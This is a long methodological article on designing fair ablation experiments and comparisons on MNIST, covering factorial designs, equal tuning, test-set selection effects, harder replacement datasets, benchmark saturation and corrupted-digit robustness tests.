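An ablation on MNIST takes five steps:

1. Name the component and its replacement. A network without a special last layer still needs some layer that produces ten scores, and the result depends on which one it gets.
2. Change only that component. Compare the number of weights and the training time too, because a component that adds weights may help just by making the network bigger.
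3. Tune both variants equally hard: the same number of settings tried, over equally wide ranges, judged on the validation set.
4. Fix the number of runs in advance and count them all.
5. Compare the average errors, and report the difference with its standard error, $\sqrt{(s_A^2+s_B^2)/r}$, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations between runs and $r$ is the number of runs per variant.

Researchers skip the third step most often. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning neural networks, sorts settings into three groups. Scientific settings are those whose effect the experiment measures. Nuisance settings must be retuned for every variant, or the comparison is unfair. Fixed settings keep one value throughout, so the conclusion may hold only for that value. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, is normally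 a nuisance setting because its best value depends on the architecture. If a variant does best at the highest or lowest learning rate tried, the range was probably too narrow, and the variant may be better than it looks.

Tuning also involves luck. Google distinguishes the variation between runs with identical settings from the variation in the search, which may select different settings when repeated. The most thorough remedy is to repeat the whole search, not only the final training. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* did this 30 times for each network, with a new split of the data and 30 new combinations of settings each time. This takes a lot of compute for large models, but an MNIST network is small enough for it to be practical.

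### One component at a time, or every combination

The usual ablation removes one component at a time from the full recipe, while a factorial experiment trains every combination of components. An and colleagues did the latter for two kinds of data augmentation, random shifts of up to 20% of the image size and random rotations of up to 20 degrees. They trained 30 networks for each of the four combinations, all with the medium grid of weights.

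| | No rotation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| No shifts | 99.678% (32.2 errors) | 99.733% (26.7 errors) |
| Shifts | 99.720% (28.0 errors) | 99.760% (24.0 errors) |

Shifts and rotation together reduce the number of errors by 8.2. Removing one at a time from the full recipe adds 2.7 errors for shifts and 4.0 for rotation, or 6.7 in total. Adding one at a time to the bare recipe reduces errors by 4.2 for shifts and 5.4 for rotation, or 9.6 in total. Neither total equals 8.2 because each kind of augmentation helps less when the other is already there.

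Statisticians call this an interaction. Let $e_{00}$ be the average number of errors with neither component, $e_{10}$ with only the first, $e_{01}$ with only the second, and $e_{11}$ with both. The main effect of the first component is its average benefit with and without the other, and the interaction is the difference between those two benefits:

$$\text{main effect} = \frac{(e_{00}-e_{10})+(e_{01}-e_{11})}{2}, \qquad \text{interaction} = (e_{01}-e_{11})-(e_{00}-e_{10})$$

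For the augmentation experiment, the main effects are 3.5 errors for shifts and 4.7 for rotation, which do add up to 8.2. The interaction is −1.5, with a 95% interval of about ±1.6. That interval includes zero, so even 120 networks are too few to establish that the two kinds of augmentation overlap.

A factorial experiment also gets more information from each run. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, a chapter of a textbook on experimental design, explains that every comparison uses all the observations, grouped differently each time. With ten runs for each of four combinations, each main effect compares 20 runs with 20 others. Testing the two components one at a time with the same precision would take 20 runs of the baseline and 20 of each variant, or 60 runs instead of 40. The interaction is harder to measure because its standard error is twice that of a main effect, so detecting it takes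 four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. The number of combinations also doubles with every component, reaching 32 for five. At that point it makes sense to remove most components one at a time and use the factorial design only for pairs that seem likely to interact.

### Capsules and branches

Byerly and colleagues ran a factorial experiment on the two main features of their network, capsules and branching. A capsule is a group of neurons that passes on several numbers together, each meant to describe a property of the digit, such as its slant or width. Branching means that the network, which has nine convolutional layers, makes separate predictions after the third, sixth and ninth layers and adds them up. For the controls, they replaced the capsules with an ordinary last layer and the three predictions with a single one at the end. They ran each combination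 ten times.

| | One branch | Three branches | Errors removed by branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layer | 99.687% (31.3 errors) | 99.755% (24.5 errors) | 6.8 |
| Capsules | 99.714% (28.6 errors) | 99.774% (22.6 errors) | 6.0 |
| Errors removed by capsules | 2.7 | 1.9 | |

(The paper prints the best average as 99.7741%, but ten runs on 10,000 images can only give an average with three decimals.)

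Branching has a main effect of (6.8 + 6.0)/2 = 6.4 errors, or 0.064 percentage points, and capsules have a main effect of (2.7 + 1.9)/2 = 2.3 errors, or 0.023 points. The interaction is 6.0 − 6.8 = −0.8 errors. The published standard deviations, between 1.1 and 1.9 images, imply a standard error of about 0.5 for each main effect and 1.0 for the interaction. Both features therefore help by more than random variation between training runs would explain. There is no sign that the benefit of either feature depends on the other, although ten runs per combination would probably miss an interaction smaller than two errors.

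Branching accounts for nearly three quarters of the total improvement, but the paper's title, *No Routing Needed Between Capsules*, mentions only capsules. An earlier version, which An and colleagues cite, named branching before capsules in its title. A reader who knew only the final title and the accuracy would wrongly credit capsules with most of the gain.

Even a clean factorial result shows only that the change made a difference, not that it did so for the reason its name suggests. The capsule layer computes the score for digit $k$ as

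$$s_k = \sum_d \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\text{BN}\bigl(\textstyle\sum_i w_{k,i,d}\,x_{i,d}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $x_{i,d}$ is number $d$ of capsule $i$ and $w_{k,i,d}$ is its weight. BN stands for batch normalisation, which rescales values to a standard average and spread over each batch of training images, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Without these two operations the formula is just a weighted sum of all the inputs, as in an ordinary last layer, and the number of weights is the same. The benefit of 2.3 errors may thus come from grouping numbers into capsules, or from an extra round of normalisation just before the output.

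The second explanation is plausible because normalisation matters a great deal in a similar network. An and colleagues trained 30 networks for each of three versions:

| Batch normalisation | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.634% | 36.6 |
| Last layer only | 99.705% | 29.5 |
| All layers | 99.760% | 24.0 |

Normalising the last layer alone removed 7.1 errors, three times the effect of capsules. Testing a network with an ordinary last layer and the same normalisation would help tell the two explanations apart. The difference of 12.6 errors between the top and bottom rows is also uncertain because An and colleagues describe a single learning-rate schedule for all their networks, and a network without normalisation may do better with a different one.

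The effect of branching might also be partly due to the number of weights. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, I estimate that the version with capsules and three branches has about 1.5 million weights and the one-branch version about 0.9 million. Some of the 6.4 errors might disappear if the one-branch network had wider layers, giving it as many weights as the three-branch version.

Ablations can also show which parts of a model are unnecessary. An earlier capsule network included a part that learned to redraw the input digit. When Byerly and colleagues added such a part to their network, it added 2.1 million weights but did not significantly change accuracy. With ten runs per version and a standard deviation of about two errors, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.5 errors, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Leaving out the extra part is still the sensible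 choice. Google recommends adopting a change only if the improvement outweighs the added complexity, and this change would more than double the size of the network to prevent at most an error or two.

### What significance across seeds leaves out

More runs reduce the uncertainty from randomness in training, but the 10,000 test images stay the same. If a component removes $g$ errors on average, and the gain comes in equal parts from $m$ images, the standard error over images is about $g/\sqrt{m}$ however many networks one trains. The 2.3 errors that capsules remove might come from just three unusual digits. The gain would then be only 1.7 standard errors, and the next 10,000 digits might contain no such cases. If the same gain came from 30 digits, it would be 5.5 standard errors. An ablation should therefore come with a list of how often each variant misreads each image, since averages and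 standard deviations over seeds do not contain this information.

Another problem is that the ablations in both MNIST papers use each network's best test score during training. The results An and colleagues published show that this doesn't lower the errors of all variants equally. They compared their medium-grid network with a more conventional one that uses max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. The medium-grid network made 3.9 fewer errors when averaged over epochs 50 to 150, but only 1.6 fewer when each network was scored at its best epoch. Picking the best epoch removed 9.9 errors from the conventional network's average and 7.7 from the medium-grid network's. This selection reduced the measured difference by more than half, and in another comparison it could just as easily create one.

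Larger experiments give more reassuring results, provided that every model is selected in the same way. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* trained 36,000 models on five tasks, including CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, a set of one-dimensional signals modelled on the digits. Each task had eight networks. Tuning every network on the test set gave the same ranking as tuning on a validation set for three tasks, and for each of the other two, one pair of neighbours swapped places. Both pairs differed by less than a quarter of the standard deviation between runs. But when only one network at a time was tuned on the test set, that network moved up at least one place in 18 of 40 cases. Tuning all networks the same way also preserves the ranking much better than the size of the gaps. On MNIST-1D, tuning on the test set added between 0.7 and 1.6 points depending on the network, whereas the effects being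 studied on MNIST are less than a tenth of a point.

(The smallest effects need the most caution. Byerly and colleagues found, to their surprise, that shifting training digits by at most two pixels worked better than shifting them as far as the margins allowed. The difference only just reached significance, in a paper with more than a dozen comparisons.)

### Weak baselines and unequal tuning

Researchers usually spend more time on their own method than on the one they compare it with. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticised papers that propose many changes without ablations, which leaves readers to assume that every change is necessary. In their main example, Gábor Melis and co-workers studied networks that predict text. Earlier papers had credited a series of improvements to new architectures, but the gains came from better tuning.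 With equal tuning, the standard LSTM, a design hardly changed since 1997, did best. Lipton and Steinhardt add that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that robustness checks and a close look at the errors can also help.

Recent studies have repeated this kind of test on a larger scale. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined LoRA, an efficient way to adapt a language model by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. Of 64 papers on improved versions, 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned all three of the settings that Lee and colleagues consider most important. They then tuned nine of the improved versions and plain LoRA equally. All ten scored within one or two percentage points of one another, and none of the nine consistently beat plain LoRA. On one small model,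 the best and worst were 0.84 points apart. The best learning rates of two methods differed tenfold, so any shared value would have disadvantaged one of them. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also reports that plain LoRA, with a suitable learning rate and scale, came first on a set of maths problems and tied for first on a programming test.

In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) rebuilt 19 methods for combining different kinds of data, such as X-rays and laboratory results, and tested them on nine datasets. None of the methods reliably beat a simple baseline. The most promising had about a 30% probability of beating it by more than one point. None of the papers they surveyed met their standards for tuning or for significance testing, and only 21% included error bars.

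Some claims survive in part. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimisers, the rules that turn measured errors into changes of the weights, train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimisers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The best new ones were still faster than a well-tuned AdamW, but none was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage shrank to 1.1 times for the largest models tested. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made it up to twice as fast, as much as most of the new methods had promised.

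These studies all concern fields where someone already suspected weak comparisons, so they don't give a rate for machine learning as a whole. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) comes closer to giving a rate for one field, the study of data made of linked items. He used a language model to extract results from 885 papers and found that 67.1% of the papers reported at least one result significantly below a value already published for the same method. That figure probably overstates how often baselines are neglected, because he compared each result with the best of many published values, which may have been lucky, and didn't correct for multiple comparisons even though the average paper contributed about 31 results. But many of the gaps were large. In 38.5% of cases, substituting the best published value would have closed at least half of the method's distance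 to the leader.

An example from MNIST shows how much the baseline can matter. Byerly and colleagues' plain network, with nine convolutional layers, one branch and an ordinary last layer, made 31.3 errors. An and colleagues trained a very similar plain network, with ten convolutional layers of the same grid size. It averaged 23.3 errors at its best epoch, within one error of Byerly and colleagues' full design with capsules and three branches. The two plain networks also differ in augmentation and in the normalisation of the last layer, so the comparison does not identify the cause of the difference. But it suggests that improving the baseline could also have removed most of the 8.7 errors that capsules and branches removed.

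### Whether the gain carries over to other data

An architecture that really is better should help on more than one dataset. Byerly and colleagues compared their full design with the plain network on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ten runs of each. A gain in accuracy can be expressed in percentage points or as the share of errors that it removes:

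$$\text{relative reduction} = \frac{e_{\text{plain}}-e_{\text{full}}}{e_{\text{plain}}}$$

| Dataset | Plain network | Full design | Gain in points | Errors removed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.687% | 99.774% | 0.09 | 28% | 0.0000002 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.041% | 93.685% | 0.64 | 9% | 0.000005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.750% | 88.929% | 0.18 | 1.6% | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.376% | 63.826% | 1.45 | 3.9% | 0.000007 |

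The full design was the most accurate on all four datasets, but the size of its advantage depends on the measure. MNIST shows the smallest gain in percentage points and the largest relative reduction in error. The gain in points matters more to someone processing a fixed number of images, because it gives the number of additional correct answers, which is 9 per 10,000 on MNIST and 145 per 10,000 on CIFAR-100. The relative reduction is more useful for judging how much of the remaining error a method removes, though when accuracy is almost perfect, a difference of a few digits can produce a large percentage.

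MNIST also has the smallest p-value, because its scores vary so little between runs. The typical standard deviation was 0.017 points on MNIST and 0.31 on CIFAR-100, so a gain of 0.09 points on MNIST is 5.3 standard deviations, while a gain of 1.45 points on CIFAR-100 is 4.7. The p-value measures how clearly a gain stands out from random variation between training runs, not how large or useful the gain is.

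Byerly and colleagues acknowledge that their network was built for digits and has few weights for a network tested on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where the plain version scored 88.75%. The eight standard networks in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* averaged between 92.3% and 95.4% on new splits of the same photographs. A gain of 0.18 points over the plain version is poor evidence that the design would improve any of these stronger networks.

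The comparison also changes capsules and branches together. On MNIST, where the factorial experiment separates their effects, capsules account for about a quarter of the gain. Measuring their share on the other datasets would require running the same four combinations on each, which would add 20 runs per dataset.

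## Moving to harder data in the same format

Near-perfect models are hard to rank because they make so few errors. On a harder task the same two training recipes make more errors, and the same proportional advantage becomes easier to detect. Suppose recipe B makes a fifth fewer errors than recipe A. With 25 and 20 errors, McNemar's exact test can never separate the two networks. With 300 and 240 errors it can, even if the networks have no errors in common:

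$$z=\frac{300-240}{\sqrt{300+240}}=2.6$$

If the proportions stay the same, *z* grows with the square root of the number of errors. Training on fewer MNIST digits or switching to a different dataset with the same image format produces more errors and requires almost no change to the code.

### Training on fewer digits

A learning curve shows how a recipe's error rate falls as the number of training images $n$ rises. Over a wide range a power law usually fits it well:

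$$e(n)\approx e_\infty + c\,n^{-\beta}$$

Here $e_\infty$ is the error rate that would remain with unlimited data, $c$ sets the height of the curve and $\beta$ its steepness. If both recipes have the same $\beta$ and their error rates are well above $e_\infty$, A needs about $(c_A/c_B)^{1/\beta}$ times as many images as B to reach the same error rate. For example, if A makes 25% more errors at every training-set size and $\beta$ is 0.5, A needs about 56% more images.

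The comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose sizes that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, such as 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 images. At the small sizes, take equally many of each digit.
2. Shuffle the training images and take the first 100, the first 300 and so on, so that each subset contains the smaller ones.
3. Train both recipes on the same subsets.
4. Repeat with a new shuffle and new seeds, at least ten times, and more often at the small sizes, where results vary most.
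5. Score every network on all 10,000 test images. For each size, average the differences between the recipes and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of repetitions to get the standard error.

For example, after training on 1,000 images, model A might average 520 errors and model B 460. If the difference has a standard deviation of 45 over ten repetitions, the standard error of the mean difference is about 14, and the gap of 60 is more than four times that. The number of labels used includes those used for tuning, so a network trained on 100 labelled digits, with settings chosen on 10,000 others, has used 10,100 labels.

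In *Not quite unreasonable effectiveness of machine learning algorithms*, Illarionov and Khudorozhkov (2018) measured how little of MNIST a good network needs. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on 100 random subsets, each containing about 4,200 images, or 7% of the training set. It reached 97% accuracy on all but one. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs all 60,000 training images to reach 97%.

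Illarionov and Khudorozhkov found that the choice of subset mattered when training on 5% of the images, about 3,000. They trained 100 networks on one random subset and 100 on a subset selected by a criterion. Only 41 of the networks trained on the random subset passed 97% accuracy, compared with 72 of those trained on the selected one. Because there was only one subset of each kind, the gap could come from the selection or from an unlucky random draw. A comparison of two training recipes should therefore use the same subsets for both and repeat the draw.

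They conclude that MNIST contains a limited number of handwriting styles, which a network soon learns. Their evidence comes from heart recordings of 23 patients, cut into short segments and divided at random between training and testing. A network trained to detect an abnormal rhythm had also learned to tell the patients apart, since a second classifier could use its inner-layer outputs to identify the right patient 95% of the time. The analogy is imperfect because those patients appear in both the training and the test data, whereas no MNIST writer does. If a few thousand digits are enough for MNIST, the styles must recur from one person to another. Nobody could check this in 2018, but with the writer labels that Yadav and Bottou recovered, researchers could draw 4,000 digits from 40 writers or from 400 and compare the results.

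Shrinking the test set along with the training set makes the accuracy measurement unreliable. Noever and Noever (2021) did this with Fashion-MNIST in *Overhead MNIST*. As they cut the data from about 10,000 images to 1,000, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 78.9% and appeared to level off at the end. But the last score came from 101 test images and has a standard error of four percentage points, so the plateau may not be real.

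A lead on small subsets may also vanish on the full data, because learning curves can cross. Greydanus (2020) found in *Scaling down Deep Learning* that pooling, which summarises neighbouring values inside a network, helped when training data were scarce but made little difference, or even did harm, when they were plentiful. A comparison at 1,000 images therefore supports a claim about learning from little data, but extending that claim to the full training set requires showing that the models keep the same order up to 60,000 images.

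### Four replacement datasets

Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) made Fashion-MNIST from product photographs on the website of Zalando, a clothing retailer. It has 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels in ten categories, such as trousers, coats and bags, split into 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It uses MNIST's file format, so a researcher only has to change the download address. In their tests, a linear model scored 84% and a plain network with one hidden layer scored 87%. Their best classifier, a support vector machine, scored 89.7%, compared with 97.3% on MNIST. They tested no convolutional networks, but users have since posted scores of about 94% on the dataset's Zalando Research page.

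Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) extended MNIST to letters in *EMNIST*, converting all 814,255 characters in NIST's collection to MNIST's format and arranging them into six datasets. The one they recommend for general use, EMNIST Balanced, has 131,600 images in 47 classes. It merges the upper and lower case of 15 letters, such as C and O, whose two forms look alike. A linear model scored 51% on it, and a plain network with 10,000 hidden units scored 78%. As a guide to what convolutional networks can do, Cohen and colleagues cite the seven-network ensemble that made 27 errors on MNIST in 2011. An ensemble of the same design reached about 92% on the same 47 classes in NIST's unbalanced data.

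EMNIST also has a digits-only set with 40,000 test images, four times as many as MNIST, but two features limit its use. Cohen and colleagues pooled NIST's images and divided them at random, so the same person's handwriting is very likely in both the training and the test set. And because MNIST comes from the same NIST forms, some of EMNIST's test digits may be in MNIST's training set. When EMNIST is used to check an MNIST result, retraining the network on EMNIST's own training set avoids this second problem.

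KMNIST contains ten characters of cursive Japanese from 35 books printed in the 18th century, in the same numbers and format as MNIST. Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature*, explain that scribes wrote some characters in several quite different ways, so a classifier has to learn more than one shape per class. They ran the same methods on both datasets:

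| Method | MNIST errors | KMNIST errors |
|---|---|---|
| Four most similar images | 286 | 844 |
| Small convolutional network | 94 | 488 |
| ResNet-18 | 44 | 218 |
| ResNet-18 with input mixup | 46 | 159 |
| ResNet-18 with manifold mixup | 46 | 117 |

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, and manifold mixup blends the outputs of inner layers as well. On MNIST neither version helps. On KMNIST manifold mixup removes 101 of 218 errors, a gap that would pass a paired test however little the errors overlapped. A researcher who had only MNIST would have dismissed a technique that nearly halves the error rate on a similar task. (The table does not rule out a lucky seed, but a difference of 101 errors is far larger than the variation between runs seen on MNIST.)

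Models can also rank differently on the two datasets. Solis, Zarkovacki and colleagues (2023), in *Recognition of Handwritten Japanese Characters Using Ensemble of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained three small networks on both MNIST and KMNIST. The second was the worst on MNIST by 1.7 points, yet it beat the first on KMNIST by 0.7 points. This reversal is weak evidence about the architectures because each network has only one score per dataset, and a single bad run on MNIST could explain it.

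MNIST-1D differs most from the original MNIST. Greydanus drew a 12-point template for each digit and wrote a program that pads, shifts, scales and tilts it, adds noise, and smooths the result into a sequence of 40 numbers. The standard version has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples. A linear model scores 32%, a plain network 68%, a convolutional network 94% and a practised human 96%.

Since a program generates the data, Greydanus could also test why the convolutional network wins. He shuffled the 40 positions, using the same new order for every example. This keeps all the information but destroys the neighbourhoods that a convolutional network relies on. The linear model and the plain network scored as before, while the convolutional network fell from 94% to 56%, below the plain one. Its advantage therefore depends on the order of the points, as expected from the theory of convolution.

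| Dataset | Classes | Training and test images | Linear model | Plain network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 and 10,000 | 88–94% | 97% to over 99% | Over 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 60,000 and 10,000 | 84% | 87% | 94% |
| EMNIST Balanced | 47 | 112,800 and 18,800 | 51% | 78% | About 92% |
| KMNIST | 10 | 60,000 and 10,000 | – | – | 95–98% |
| MNIST-1D | 10 | 4,000 and 1,000 | 32% | 68% | 94% |

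The scores come from different research groups using different settings, so only large gaps mean much. The range of scores for linear models on MNIST shows how much these details matter.

### Choosing a replacement

A wide gap between a linear model and a convolutional one does not guarantee a visible gap between two good convolutional networks. For those, the number of errors and the number of test images decide. Suppose a new recipe removes 10% of the errors, and the share of discordant images is half the old error rate $e$. The formula for an 80% chance of a significant paired result then becomes

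$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.5\,e}{(0.1\,e)^2}=\frac{392}{e}$$

so halving the error rate doubles the number of test images required.

| Dataset | Error rate of a good network | Test images needed | Test images available |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.44% | 89,000 | 10,000 |
| KMNIST | 2.2% | 18,000 | 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.7% | 6,900 | 10,000 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 8.2% | 4,800 | 18,800 |
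| MNIST-1D | 6% | 6,500 | 1,000 |

By this measure, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST Balanced are large enough to show a 10% improvement, but KMNIST is not. The standard MNIST-1D test set is much too small, but the program that generated it can produce 100,000 more examples. The calculation assumes that the new recipe removes the same share of errors on every dataset, which is often false. For example, the capsule network with three branches removed 28% of the errors on MNIST and 9% on Fashion-MNIST.

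The ceiling is harder to establish. People scored only 83.5% on Fashion-MNIST, but that can't be its ceiling, since ordinary convolutional networks score ten points higher. Clanuwat and colleagues take the low human score as a sign that many shirts, T-shirts and coats look alike at this size. They believe KMNIST has a higher ceiling because trained readers can recognize each way of writing a character, though they did not measure how accurately such readers do so.

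Noever and Noever's experiment suggests why. A volunteer with a design degree labelled 1,270 of the images twice and scored 85% both times. The score on shirts fell from 58% to 34% between attempts, while the score on T-shirts rose from 75% to 96%, apparently because the volunteer had changed where they drew the line between the two categories. A network learns from 60,000 examples where Zalando draws that line, so the human figure mostly measures unfamiliarity with the retailer's categories. About seven in 1,000 images were mislabelled or very hard to assign, for instance because they showed two garments, and this rate is a better clue to the highest achievable accuracy. It suggests roughly 70 doubtful test images, although with a sample this small the number could be from 30 to 140.

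In EMNIST Balanced, a handwritten 1, a capital I and a small l can be the same stroke, and the conversion to 28 by 28 pixels removes differences in size, so no classifier can reliably tell them apart from the image alone.

The most important criterion is whether the dataset is relevant to the claim. Someone who wants to read digits better needs more handwriting, so EMNIST or the 50,000 digits that Yadav and Bottou recovered are more suitable than Fashion-MNIST. A claim about images in general needs at least one dataset without handwriting. MNIST-1D and its shuffled version directly test whether an architecture exploits the order of its inputs. It also helps to have published scores for comparison, and Fashion-MNIST has many. It accounted for 52.9% of the research on fashion images counted in *Convolutional Neural Networks and Vision Transformers for Fashion MNIST Classification* (2024), a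 literature review covering 2020 to 2024.

### The dispute over using MNIST at all

Some researchers would drop MNIST altogether. Xiao, announcing Fashion-MNIST on his blog in 2017, gave three reasons: it is too easy, researchers have overused it, and it does not represent modern computer vision. He also argued that a method that works on MNIST may still fail elsewhere, in reply to the common defence that a method that fails on MNIST won't work at all. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) adds that such a clean dataset steered research towards algorithms that exploit clean data, and says MNIST now serves more as a sanity check than as a benchmark. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* reports a wide consensus that MNIST is too easy for research.

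The calls to abandon MNIST had little effect. Noever and Noever counted over 48,000 publications related to it by January 2021, a quarter of them from 2020. It is still commonly used as the first in a series of test datasets. For example, *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) tests a quantum classifier on MNIST, then on Fashion-MNIST, then on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

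Overuse is the weakest of Xiao's objections, since 43 of 45 pairs of models kept their order on fresh digits. The objection that results do not transfer is more serious. *Which research results will generalize?*, an essay from the machine learning group Princeton LIPS, argues that "algorithm A works better than algorithm B" is just the kind of result that probably won't carry over, because datasets differ in what helps an algorithm do well. Greydanus, who defends small datasets, gives an example. He let a program learn the best activation function (the non-linear step between a network's layers) on MNIST-1D, where it clearly beat the usual ones, but it ranked near the middle on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

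Greydanus argues for small data by comparing it to fruit flies, which geneticists study because they breed in days and cost little, and whose genes have still helped them learn a great deal about humans. He lists widely used methods that began as MNIST experiments, including dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and Adam, a popular optimiser. The list is evidence that ideas can transfer, but it contains only successes. Nobody has counted the ideas that worked on MNIST and then failed elsewhere, so the list can't show how well success on MNIST predicts success on other data.

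The stronger argument is about controlled experiments. One example is double descent, in which test error rises as a network grows, then falls again once the network is large enough to fit every training example. Greydanus reproduced it on MNIST-1D in 25 minutes of computing time, according to his blog post of the same title (2020). He also found that the location of the peak depends on how training measures error. With log loss, the peak came where the number of weights equals the number of training examples, and with squared error, where it equals that number times the number of classes. Locating such a peak requires training networks of many sizes, which is slow and expensive with large models.

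*omniscaling to mnist*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, makes a similar case from three projects. In one, the author's team found that a language model can pick up another model's preferences by training on number sequences the other model generated. To check that the effect was not specific to language models, they tested small MNIST networks and found it there too. The author also trained 256 MNIST networks for ten epochs each in 15 seconds on one graphics processor. Detecting a true difference of one image between two recipes takes about 63 runs of each, which would take only seconds at that speed.

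The same essay concedes that its guiding assumption, that good ideas work at every scale, is false. Language models succeed partly by exploiting features of language that MNIST lacks. One reader replied that small experiments are often sensible but that MNIST is too trivial a place to start.

Much of the dispute disappears once we specify what the dataset is used for. The first fault Greydanus lists in MNIST is that it barely separates linear, plain and convolutional models, which is also Xiao's complaint. Greydanus's examples of good small-scale science are studies of why something happens, and he recommends repeating the promising ones on larger models. None of this supports choosing one network over another because it classifies four more test images correctly.

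### Replacements become saturated too

A harder dataset separates models for only a few years. Xiao and colleagues' best score on Fashion-MNIST in 2017 was 89.7%. By 2020 the published record was 96.91%, and Noever and Noever mention convolutional networks above 97%. They also note that the top five systems were within a fraction of a percentage point of one another. A gap of 0.2 points, say 310 errors against 290, is not significant if 200 images are discordant (*z* = 1.4). But 300 errors is well above the 70 or so doubtful images, so models may still have room to improve, unless many more of the shirts and T-shirts are impossible to tell apart.

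MNIST-1D is also becoming saturated. *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (Beebe, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) added three more advanced convolutional designs to Greydanus's comparison. The two best, which combine information from distant points in the sequence, came close to or passed the human score of 96% within 1,000 training steps and were nearly perfect after 2,000. MNIST-1D still separates these designs from a linear model, but the best are hard to rank against each other on the standard 1,000 test examples. Researchers can easily make a harder version by increasing the noise or shifts in the program that generates the data.

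Language models have saturated much harder tests even faster. Nearly half of the 60 text benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined were already saturated. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was supposed to last. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

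The rise is real, but the scores come from two versions of the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the new version, released in June, corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so 19 of the original 48 were faulty in some way. If all 19 had wrong answers, a perfect solver would have scored 60% on the old version. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% is 18 of 48 problems. If none of those 18 was among the seven removed, dropping the seven would by itself raise its score to 44%.

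The faults had the opposite effect to MNIST's wrong labels, which a classifier can match because there are only ten possible answers. A model is much less likely to match a wrong mathematical answer by accident, so errors in the answer key lower good models' scores and make a test look harder than it is.

Epoch AI has since moved to problems that mathematicians had not solved. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 of the 652 open problems on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. A computer program checks each proof, so the scores don't depend on an answer key that could contain errors. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. The new test leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it can't yet rank these models, because a split of 2 to 0 has an exact p-value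 of 0.5 and the four models with no solutions are tied.

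## Testing models on corrupted and adversarial digits

Two models that classify clean digits almost perfectly can differ greatly in accuracy on digits that are blurred or obscured by fog. Robustness tests measure this difference by changing the test images and keeping their labels. Most don't require retraining, so they can be run on finished models.

A corruption is a change, such as blur or fog, that is chosen without regard to the model and leaves the digit readable to a person. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes corruption robustness as a model's average performance over a set of changes, and adversarial robustness as its performance under the worst small change.

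### The 15 corruptions of MNIST-C

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) applies 15 corruptions to the 10,000 MNIST test images, producing 15 new test sets with the original labels. Some imitate a poor camera or a badly placed digit: two kinds of random noise, blur from movement or frosted glass, shear, rotation, and changes in size and position. Others raise the brightness, add fog or splashes, or draw dotted lines or zigzags across the digit. The stripe corruption inverts the pixels in a vertical band, and the Canny edges corruption leaves only the outlines.

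To build MNIST-C, Mu and Gilmer started with 31 corruptions. They made each one strong enough to lower the accuracy of convolutional networks, and checked by eye that the digits were still legible. They then trained networks on many combinations of corruptions to find out which ones caused similar failures, and kept 15 that were difficult, realistic and different from one another.

Mu and Gilmer tested six models: an ordinary convolutional network trained on clean digits, three convolutional networks trained to resist adversarial examples, a capsule network, and a generative model called ABS. The capsule network differs in design from Byerly and colleagues'. ABS learns a model of each digit and classifies an image as the digit whose model best accounts for it. The table shows accuracies in percent for four of the six.

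| Test images | Ordinary network | Capsule network | One adversarially trained network | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.22 | 99.39 | 98.40 | 98.99 |
| Shot noise | 98.26 | 98.27 | 98.05 | 97.34 |
| Impulse noise | 95.20 | 85.45 | 57.47 | 97.10 |
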